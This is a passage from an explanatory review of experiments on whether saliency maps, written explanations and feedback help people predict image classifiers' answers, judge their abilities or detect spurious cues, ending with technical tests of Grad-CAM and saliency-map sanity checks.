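The maps helped people predict the model's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. The helpful examples improved predictions of correct answers compared with the random sets, but had no significant effect on predictions of mistakes. They were most useful for unfamiliar categories, perhaps because someone who cannot tell two terrier breeds apart needs to see what each looks like.

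Yang and colleagues concluded that the explanations reduced belief projection. They did in the sense that people chose the true category less often, but people would also do this if the explanations merely made them doubt the classifier, without showing them when it was wrong. The measures used earlier for surveys and mammograms can help separate general doubt from a better ability to recognize mistakes. Here, *d′* describes how well participants distinguished the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes, and a negative *c* means they leaned towards expecting a correct answer.

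| | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| *c* | −0.75 | −0.48 |

Participants with explanations were much less likely to expect a correct answer but only slightly better at telling when to expect one. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages, and the explanations helped some people far more than others. However, the separate results for maps show a similar pattern. Maps lowered the odds that participants chose the true category by about 35% when the classifier was wrong and by about 43% when it was right, so they did not increase doubt more when the classifier was wrong.

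The experiment also has a practical limit, because participants saw the explanation of an answer while predicting it, and the program had chosen the examples to lead them to that answer. An operator who has such an explanation could normally see the answer too, so she would benefit more from a rule she could apply to the next image before the system responds. Testing whether people have learned such a rule requires removing the explanations before asking for predictions.

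### What the explanations would do for a better classifier

Two-thirds of the classifier's answers in the experiment were wrong, which favoured explanations that help people predict mistakes. Most systems in use are right far more often. Fidelity is the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by accuracy, so it can be recalculated for a better classifier by assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as in the experiment.

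The explanations reduced sensitivity by 6.36 percentage points and raised specificity by 11.44. They therefore increase fidelity only when 11.44 × (1 − *a*) is greater than 6.36 × *a*, where *a* is the classifier's accuracy. This is true when *a* is below about 64%.

| Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity without explanations | Fidelity with explanations | Extra mistakes predicted per 1,000 images | Extra correct answers wrongly doubted per 1,000 images |
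|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | 57 | 32 |
| 80% | 74.7% | 71.9% | 23 | 51 |
| 95% | 82.6% | 77.2% | 6 | 60 |

At 95% accuracy, the explanations would lower fidelity by more than five points. Someone who always expected the classifier to be right, like Operator A in the earlier example, would have a fidelity of 95%, higher than either group.

Predicting mistakes may still matter more than overall fidelity, because the two kinds of wrong prediction have different consequences. A safety inspector who doubts a correct output may spend a minute rechecking a photograph, but if she trusts a wrong one, she may miss a crack in a bridge. At 95% accuracy, the explanations would lead to about 10.6 needless doubts for every additional mistake predicted, so they would be worthwhile if a missed mistake did more than 10.6 times as much harm as a needless check. An inspector might accept that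 ratio, but a driver who brakes whenever she doubts her car might not, since needless braking on a motorway is dangerous.

The rates may not carry over. The researchers chose many categories that the classifier confused or classified especially poorly, and a better classifier may make different kinds of mistakes. People also adjust to how often a system fails if they get feedback. Still, the calculation shows that a gain in fidelity on a set with many mistakes can become a loss in ordinary use.

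### Learning a model's quirks from feedback

A person may learn more from watching a system's answers than from explanations of them. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested this in *It Takes Two to Tango* with a model they called Vicki, which answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Vicki was right 62.2% of the time on a standard test, compared with 83.3% for people.

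Many of Vicki's errors followed patterns. It often answered "2" when asked how many of something there were, and "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, whatever the photograph showed. It also answered questions that made no sense. When asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to name a dominant colour in the image.

The researchers first asked 88 people, who knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images, whether it would answer particular questions correctly. They expected it to succeed 75.46% of the time, but it succeeded 61.52% of the time. They were especially optimistic about counting, which Vicki did badly. Based on the published totals, people correctly predicted about 79% of Vicki's successes and 30% of its failures. These figures are close to those for participants in the barn experiment who received no explanations, although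 the people here predicted success or failure rather than a specific answer.

In the next experiment, each participant considered one question, such as "Is it raining?", across 100 photographs. Some saw the correct prediction after each of the first 50, and everyone made predictions for the other 50 without feedback. Feedback raised the accuracy of predicting success or failure from 62.66% to about 75.8%, and the accuracy of predicting Vicki's exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%.

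Part of this improvement came from learning which answers Vicki gave most often. It usually answered "no" to the question about rain, so a participant could do well there without understanding how it used the image. But always guessing Vicki's most common answer to each question would have predicted only 31.43% of its answers. Participants who had received feedback must therefore have also learned something about how its answers varied between photographs, such as which scenes led it to answer "daytime".

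Some participants trained on montages of 4 to 16 photographs for which Vicki had given the same answer, which was a faster way of showing the patterns. During training, they guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 49.3% for people who saw single photographs. On the later test with single photographs, they scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the other group. An operator may find a training display clear but learn less from it that she can apply to new cases.

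Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some people explanations in addition to feedback. The explanations either showed Vicki's confidence in its top five answers or highlighted the image regions that had influenced its answer, using the model's own attention maps or Grad-CAM. None significantly improved people's predictions. While trying out the tasks, the researchers found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

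Only two people took part for each combination of question, task and explanation, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Vicki's scores did contain information about its failures, because a small neural network given the scores for all 1,000 answers predicted success or failure with 81% accuracy. The network had trained on about 81,000 examples, while people saw only 50 examples and a bar chart of five scores. Better displays of the model's uncertainty might therefore help, even though the ones tested did not.

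### Saliency maps on similar images

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing a rule that people could apply to a new image. Its 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a neural network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph were 12 similar images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw saliency maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the maps could not directly reveal the answer.

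People with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the outcomes, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct prediction in 14. Showing the network's numerical scores did not significantly help. Confidence was similar in all groups, with a typical rating of "slightly confident".

Participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Like the people who were introduced to Vicki, they overestimated a system they had not used before, even though half of the examples beside each photograph showed it failing.

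Maps seem to have helped people mainly in predicting the network's mistakes. The paper's conclusion gives accuracies of 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the people who saw maps. If so, and if the groups were equal in size, people without maps predicted about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses, while both groups predicted about 79% of the correct detections. Unlike in the barn experiment, the maps would then have helped with mistakes without reducing sensitivity. This evidence is only suggestive. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not fully balance the order of the photographs, and they included no images in which the network correctly reported nothing.

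The maps had a larger effect on which cues people thought the network used. Participants also listed features they believed influenced it. Features that a map could highlight, such as a horse's legs or outline, made up 83.9% of those listed by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those listed by people who did not. People without maps more often mentioned the background or general properties such as colour.

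The maps changed what people noticed much more than how well they predicted the network's answers. This may be because the maps changed people's beliefs about cues without making those beliefs more accurate. A map of important pixels cannot easily show the effect of lighting or contrast, which may affect the network's answer across the whole image. Someone who learns from maps to watch for legs may also not know how much legs matter, or what the network will do if the legs are visible but the head is not.

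### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Whether a saliency map helps people predict a classifier's answers depends heavily on what they have to learn. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared three tasks in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers to seven new images. They did this three times, with new images each time. Participants had no maps during the tests, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

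In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that untrained people could not easily tell apart. In the third, participants had to predict when ResNet-50 would confuse red foxes with kit foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of each classifier's answers were wrong, so people could not do well just by naming the animal.

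The table shows the average share of answers that people predicted across the three tests. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Simple gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

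The uninformative maps highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier. They were included to test whether any coloured overlay would help by making people look more carefully, and it did not. A simple gradient map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the classifier's output, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for the wolves, but its benefit for the leaves was not statistically significant. The simple gradient map showed the opposite pattern. SmoothGrad helped significantly with both. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. A method's score on a standard test of faithfulness did not predict how useful it was.

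Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when people need to know what the classifier used as well as where it is. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, people can tell that the classifier used the snow, because it is easy to recognise and has nothing to do with the animal. But they can't tell from a map that highlights a fox's ears whether the classifier used their width, shape or colour. In support of this, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

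The explanation is plausible but rests on only three tasks, and just one involved confusion between similar animals. Participants may also have needed more practice on the fox task. They saw 15 training images in total, while the people who learned Vicki's quirks saw 50 and received feedback on each.

A 2022 medical experiment supports the distinction between where a classifier finds evidence and what that evidence is. *GANterfactual* tested how well non-experts could predict whether a classifier would find pneumonia in 12 chest X-rays. Some people saw saliency maps, and others saw counterfactual images, which were versions of an X-ray altered to show what would change the classifier's answer. Those who saw counterfactual images predicted significantly better. The classifier relied on how cloudy parts of the lung were. The saliency maps highlighted similar places in clear and cloudy lungs,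 while the counterfactual images showed the cloudiness increasing or decreasing.

### When maps help across 68 studies

In her 2024 review of 68 user studies, Müller tried to identify when saliency maps improve people's performance. The review includes the experiments on Vicki, on cats and horses, and on foxes. Forty-seven of the studies compared maps with a baseline without explanations. Of these, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a harm and 70.2% no effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

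The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could report several outcomes. An experiment in which maps helped with wolves, made no difference for foxes and slowed people down would count under all three headings. The figures therefore do not mean that a map has a 55% chance of helping. They also count small and large experiments equally, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

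Maps helped most consistently when people had to discover that a model relied on an irrelevant cue, such as the snow behind the wolves. They also helped people learn a successful strategy that was new to them, as with the leaves. They did not help people understand why a model confused similar classes, and there was no convincing evidence that they helped people classify images themselves.

Even for detecting faults, whether the maps helped depended on what caused the fault. In one study in the review, maps led people to judge a model more realistically when it relied on a misleading correlation, but not when it had learned from wrongly labelled images or received images unlike those in its training. An inspector who finds nothing suspicious in a set of maps could therefore still be missing a fault with one of the other two causes.

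The effect of maps also depended on whether people had to judge the model or the image. Maps tended to help people predict or evaluate the model more when its answer was wrong, but they helped people classify the image only when the model was right. A correct model can direct people to the relevant part of an image, while a mistaken one can direct them to the wrong part and make the error look reasonable. This fits the reader studies, in which image explanations often failed to protect clinicians making a diagnosis from wrong advice.

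Of the 25 studies that compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other explanations, 76% found the ordinary maps worse in at least one comparison. Maps were consistently more helpful when combined with information about what the model had recognised in the highlighted area. Researchers had often invented the combinations they tested, so independent tests would be useful.

### Predictions about newer systems

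Müller completed her literature search in February 2024, and the image models in the experiments above are older than that. Much of the recent prediction research on generative AI concerns text or choices rather than images. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what generative AI would choose in decision problems such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. People projected their own choices onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people, but their average predictions were much less accurate for the AI. This suggests that projection is a general habit that works better for predicting people than machines.

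In a more controlled experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each graph had determined the answer, and it overlapped with the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the answers for 20 more without it.

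Predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Accurate prediction is therefore imperfect evidence of a correct mental model, since a person can predict the system's answers from a rule it does not follow. Participants' ratings of their own understanding corresponded to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so people given faulty explanations could not rely on their sense of having understood.

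People had little prior knowledge of the line graphs to project onto the model, which made the effect of the explanations easier to isolate. For the same reason, the experiment is a poor guide to how people predict answers about photographs of barns or stopped cars, where they usually have strong opinions.

Researchers are also testing whether written explanations help people predict what language models will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a design in which people and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after reading the model's own explanations. Language models are cheaper test subjects than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanations. A language model might predict the answer from prior knowledge of the question. Its success would then be weak evidence that the explanation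 would help an operator.

These experiments are also harder to run with current image models, because the models rarely make mistakes. Vicki failed on about 42% of the photographs in the feedback experiment, so 50 training examples would contain about 21 failures. A model that is right 97% of the time would fail only once or twice in 50 examples on average, and a participant would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures. Researchers can add more failures to the training examples, but they then have to tell people how rare failures are in ordinary use, or people may learn to doubt the model too often.

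## Experiments in which people judge a vision system's abilities

Buyers and safety inspectors look at a sample of a system's outputs to decide what it can do and whether it is fit to use. They seldom predict its output image by image. Researchers have imitated these decisions by showing people a system's outputs and asking them to rate its abilities. The ratings are easiest to interpret when the experimenter has disabled one ability, because a high rating for that ability must be wrong.

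### Questions about colour, answered from grey images

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) secretly gave grey versions of some pictures to three models that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in writing. This prevented the models from recognising colours in those pictures. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour. Half of them saw only the models' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations.

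The researchers chose 64 cases in which a model received a grey picture and 64 in which it received a colour one. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it, so the missing colour accounted for every error. Each participant judged 32 cases of both kinds and rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5 each time.

One question was which season a photograph showed. Given the photograph in colour, a model answered "summer". Given the grey version, it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The grey version had no colour, so the model had probably guessed that the trees were green because trees usually are. But a participant looking at the colour photograph could reasonably take the explanation as evidence that the model had recognised the trees' colour.

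The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the published figures for each model and set of pictures.

| Ability | Grey input, answer only | Grey input, with explanation | Colour input, answer only | Colour input, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
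| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the models received grey pictures, explanations significantly raised every rating. Some of the increase may have been justified, because a grey picture still shows shapes and an explanation can mention them correctly. Correct statements about shapes do not justify the higher rating for colour recognition.

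The explanations did not persuade people that the wrong answers were right. Both groups judged these answers incorrect about nine times in ten. Participants also noticed that the explanations did not fit the pictures, giving them a median of 1 out of 5 for consistency with the image but 4 for fluency. People can therefore reject both an answer and the reason for it, and still think more highly of the system that produced them.

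In Sieker and colleagues' results for colour input, explanations lowered the average competence rating from 4.48 to 4.29 when the answers were correct, mainly because participants thought less of one model, PJ-X, after reading its explanations. This does not support their conclusion that explanations make a system seem more competent however well it performs. Overall, the explanations made the impaired and unimpaired models seem more alike, narrowing the gap between their ratings for colour recognition from 2.71 points to 2.23.

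Participants who saw no explanations already rated colour recognition slightly below the other three specific abilities, possibly because the questions gave them a clue. Half of the cases used computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and 59 of those 64 questions mentioned colour, compared with three of the 64 about photographs. These participants rated colour recognition clearly lowest for the computer-generated scenes, but about the same as material recognition for the photographs. Explanations widened the average gap between colour and the other three abilities only from 0.26 to 0.37 points, so they did little to help people identify the fault.

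The experiment was a hard test in one respect, because it mixed cases with grey and colour input. Participants therefore never watched one system fail in the same way repeatedly, as the owner of a robot with a broken camera would. They also did not have to predict any answers, so the ratings measure what they believed about the models but not how well they could have anticipated the next error.

Sieker and colleagues used small, specialised models and left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Newer vision-language models answer easy visual questions far more reliably, though they still made mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 exam. That exam tested the models' answers, not what people concluded from their explanations, so it does not show whether the 2024 result still holds.

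### A detector that cannot judge danger

Participants in the colour experiment had to work out the limitation for themselves. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, told people about a limitation in advance, but their ratings did not reflect it. In three experiments with 33 laypeople each, participants acted as auditors of software that detects people near railway tracks. An instruction video explained that the software only detected people and could not evaluate risks, such as whether someone might step onto the tracks.

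Participants watched 48 sequences of ten images, in which red ellipses marked the people the AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the ellipses by hand, and there was no real AI. After each sequence, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job and explained their rating in writing.

In the first experiment, the average rating was 95.0 when the software marked everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain view. But the location of the missed person made a larger difference. The table gives the ratings when the software missed people who were hard to see, for instance because they were far away, partly hidden or in an unusual posture.

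| Location of the missed person | Under 40 metres from the train | 40 to 80 metres | Over 80 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Outside the train's path | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

The highest and lowest ratings differed by 45.6 points, and the gaps in the other two experiments were about 42 and 40 points. Visibility could explain some of this, since missing someone nearby seems less excusable than missing someone barely visible in the distance. But when the missed people were within 40 metres of the train, ratings still differed by 32 points depending on whether those people were in its path. When the missed people were in plain view, this difference was about 19 points. Danger therefore seems to have affected the ratings separately from visibility, although the scenes also differed in other ways.

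A low rating does not prove that a participant had the wrong mental model. She may have forgotten the instructions and assumed that the software would prioritize detecting people in danger, or she may have understood its task and considered it worse to miss someone who could be killed. Participants' written explanations do not show which explanation is right. They often mentioned how far the person was from the train (15% of explanations) or that the person was on the tracks (14%), but hardly ever discussed what the AI could or should be able to infer. A few participants gave the software lower ratings for marking people who were obviously safe. This is harder to explain as concern about consequences, because the software was supposed to mark everyone.

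### Consequences for safety audits

Someone auditing a train's person detector needs to know how often it misses people and how dangerous those misses are. A single rating combines the two, so it can change with the choice of test scenes even if the detector performs equally well. Suppose the detector misses one hard-to-see person in each of 20 out of 100 sequences. Based on the average ratings from the first experiment, it would score about 83 if all the missed people were close to the train and in its path, but about 92 if they were all far away and outside its path.

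To avoid this problem, the auditor could first count the misses by location, posture and visibility, and then assess the danger separately. The record should still include location, because a detector that often misses people lying down is especially dangerous on a railway, even if it rarely misses anyone standing on a platform.

Participants also rated whole sequences lower than the average of their individual images. When the software missed people in plain view, for example, the sequences averaged 53.9 and the images 69.0. An auditor who compared one detector's sequence ratings with another's image ratings could mistake this difference for a difference in performance.

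A false alarm lowered participants' ratings less when the software had also missed someone. In the second experiment, a false alarm, such as marking a safety vest as a person, lowered the average rating by about 16 points compared with perfect detection. In the third, adding a false alarm to a sequence with a missed person lowered it by about six more points. Some participants thought the software should mark a pram as a person because there might be a child inside. An auditor who shares this view might not record the false alarm, and an engineer reading the auditor's report would then not learn that the detector confuses prams with people.

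Müller acknowledges that professional auditors might judge differently. AI experts might pay more attention to what the software was designed to do, while railway experts might give even more weight to danger.

### Easy mistakes and excuses for mistakes

People in the railway experiment may have been stricter when the system missed something in plain view because they judged it by their own eyesight. Müller cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, which found that people tended to distrust detectors that failed on images people found easy, and to underestimate how reliable those detectors were. Misses and false alarms affected trust similarly when both were easy to notice.

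Belief projection, which the barn and flagpole experiment measured directly, could produce this effect. Suppose a detector misses 10% of targets, whether people find them easy or difficult. A user who sees it miss 10% of the easy targets might assume that it misses 40% of the difficult ones. If half of all targets are difficult, she will expect it to miss 25% overall. Her reasoning would be sensible for a human assistant, but it leads her to underestimate this detector.

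A later experiment, reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), measured difficulty by each person's own success. Seventy-five people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. They reported their trust after each of 40 trials. When the aid was wrong, their trust fell marginally more if they had been right on their own. It also fell more if their final answer was wrong.

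In the railway experiment, the software's failures to detect people in plain view may have seemed erratic, as well as being mistakes on easy cases. In many of those sequences, the software detected a person and then lost them, whereas it often missed distant people only until they came closer. Participants commented on such losses in their explanations. A driver might be similarly alarmed if the icon for the car ahead disappeared from her display while the car was still in full view.

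People may be more willing to trust a system that makes mistakes if they know why it makes them. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

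This complicates the earlier argument that drivers learn more from a failure if they know what kind of situation caused it. Someone who learns that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers could check its advice more carefully on photographs with deep shadows. But she could also use the explanation to excuse every false alarm and trust the aid more on all photographs. An experimenter could distinguish these responses by measuring reliance separately on photographs with and without deep shadows. If the explanation has improved her mental model, she should rely on the aid less when a photograph has deep shadows.

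### Models that are right for the wrong reason

A fault is harder to find when users see no mistakes. A model can give correct answers by using a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training images but has no real connection with it. For example, a model might learn to recognise arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray and perform well until another hospital starts using the model.

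In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps help people find faults in a model. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

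Testers using three different kinds of map gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, and a model that relied on the background 2, 2 and 3. Most noticed that the maps for the second model did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, yet some still recommended it. They were more decisive about models with other faults, such as one trained on wrongly labelled images, but mostly because they saw that the predictions were wrong.

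The saliency maps could show that a model relied on the background. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on birds against the sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. With no animal in the picture, the model could distinguish sky from bamboo 97% of the time, and the maps clearly highlighted the background. Testers gave lower ratings to the model that relied on the background, which suggests that the maps made them more cautious. But every tester saw maps, so the experiment could not show how much of this caution the maps caused.

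### Known and unknown faults

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The experiment included people who saw no explanations, and it varied whether participants knew in advance which spurious cues the dog classifier might use. Participants rated a sound model and a faulty one on the same five-point scale.

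The participants who received explanations saw saliency maps, concept scores or influential examples. Concept scores showed how strongly the model's answer depended on features that someone had chosen to test. Influential examples were the training images that had most affected the answer.

| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, with warning | Faulty model, with warning |
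|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated it one point below the sound model, which suggests they were somewhat suspicious of it but not enough to reject it. The influential examples did not appear to help people tell the models apart, since the median rating was 3 in every case. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide smaller differences.

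The warning matters because someone has to decide which concepts to test. An engineer can check whether an arthritis model uses a hospital tag by collecting images with such tags and measuring how much the model's answer depends on what those images have in common. If she tests only clinically relevant features, such as particular joints, she may find nothing unusual. In a related test on hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that concept scores for the bones did not reveal that a model was relying on a tag.

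An engineer using saliency maps needs to look at images that contain the tag. If only 2% of the X-rays have the tag and she inspects 20 at random, there is a 67% chance that she will see no tag. Even if she sees one, the map may mislead her, because maps in the researchers' tests often highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. An engineer who already suspected the tag might therefore reject a sound model. Neither saliency maps nor concept scores reliably revealed that a model was using a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

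An engineer who already suspects the tag can test it more simply by adding it to images that lack it and checking whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to confirm which of their models were faulty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to the category associated with the cue in more than 85% of cases, and as sound if it did so in fewer than 10%. The test requires no saliency map, but it works only for cues that someone has thought of. Explanations would therefore be most valuable for finding unknown faults, but in this experiment they were least effective at exposing them.

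People can sometimes find a fault they weren't warned about. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, they did so using saliency maps for a classifier of huskies and wolves. But half of that classifier's answers were wrong, and snow is easier to recognise as irrelevant than the bone density highlighted for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

A more recent approach shows people a list of the concepts a model uses and lets them pick out the suspicious ones. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious, using two kinds of model and two sets of images. People recognise a suspicious concept on a list more easily than they think of it unprompted, so this might help them find faults they would otherwise miss. But six sessions with volunteers trained in computer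 science are too few to tell how often a radiologist or a railway inspector would find the fault. The method also cannot reveal a cue that is missing from the list, and people may remove a useful concept because they would not have used it themselves.

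## Technical tests of whether explanations show what the model used

An explanation can correct an operator's mistaken belief only if it reflects what the model used, it covers the failure in question, and the operator reads it correctly. Experiments with people test all three conditions at once. For instance, when testers failed to reject a faulty dog classifier, the saliency maps may have been wrong or the testers may have misread them. Researchers can check the first two conditions without participants by altering the model or the image and seeing whether the explanation changes as it should.

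### How Grad-CAM computes its map

Several of the earlier experiments used Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position in the image. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "vehicle", a program takes these steps:

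1. It runs the photograph through the network and stores the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. In two networks common at the time, each was a grid of 14 by 14 numbers.
2. It calculates the gradient, which is how much the network's score for "vehicle" would change if each number in the grids rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map. The average, α*ₖ* for feature map *k*, is a weight that estimates how much the pattern counts towards "vehicle".
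4. At each position, it multiplies the value of every feature map, A*ₖ*, by its weight and adds up the products: Σ α*ₖ*A*ₖ*.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero, so that only evidence in favour of "vehicle" remains, and stretches the grid over the photograph as a coloured overlay.

A slower way than Grad-CAM to find the important regions of a photograph is to cover one part at a time and record how far the network's score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods highlighted very similar regions in a photograph of a cat and a dog. This is some evidence that Grad-CAM can correctly show which regions a network used.

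The last step limits what an operator can learn about a failure. If a signpost beside a stopped car lowered the score for "vehicle", the map for "vehicle" would not show that effect. The map is also coarse. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of the grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a distant car might fill only one cell.

### Where a model responded and which property it used

Adding up the feature maps in step 4 discards information about which pattern contributed. Suppose two networks each have only two feature maps, one for lit tail lights and one for a car's outline. Both patterns appear at the rear of the stopped car with a strength of 2.

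| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of tail lights | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight of outline | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Map value at the car's rear, lights on | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Map value at the car's rear, lights off | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The maps are identical when the car's lights are on, so someone who saw them would have no reason to expect network A to miss an unlit car and network B to recognise it. Switching off the lights in the photograph reveals the difference, but each network's score on the altered photograph would show it without the maps.

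Real networks have hundreds of feature maps in a layer, and few correspond to a simple property. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this problem in discussing a photograph of a cat that their network had labelled "tiger cat". Their heatmap located the cat but did not make clear why the network had chosen that kind of cat.

To fix this, they multiplied the map by the output of another method, Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones on the way. The combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes in fine detail. But Guided Backpropagation alone produced nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", which was already a reason to doubt that the detail had much to do with the label.

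### Scrambling what the model has learned

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output, until none remained. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels of over 95% of these images but did no better than chance on new ones, because the shuffled labels were unrelated to what the images showed.

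The researchers applied the weight test to Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and both tests to smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or clothing.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
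| Integrated Gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Signs changed, but the object's shape remained visible | Signs changed, but the object's shape remained visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still highlighted plausible parts |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Not described separately |

The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM thus remained even after the network had lost everything it had learned. The stripes on the tiger cat may have appeared in the map simply because they were prominent in the photograph. An edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, produced very similar pictures. A person who sees a bird's outline in such a picture can easily mistake it for evidence that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

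Integrated Gradients retains the object's shape for a different reason. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel's value and a baseline, usually black. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has a value of zero and so scores zero, which makes the digit stand out whatever the network has learned. The network's influence appears mostly in the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label. A map that shows only the size of each score hides these signs.

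### Objections to the randomisation test

Failing the weight test is strong evidence that a map cannot help anyone debug that network, but passing it proves much less, because a program that drew a new random pattern every time would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, reports that the maps changed when the weights were scrambled, and concludes that they highlight what the model really sees. The change in the maps is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it.

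The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures. On one, which compares the structure of two pictures, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM therefore passed only on the other measures and on visual inspection. Its maps may have scored as similar in structure because they are smooth and coarse, which makes even maps of different regions look alike on this measure.

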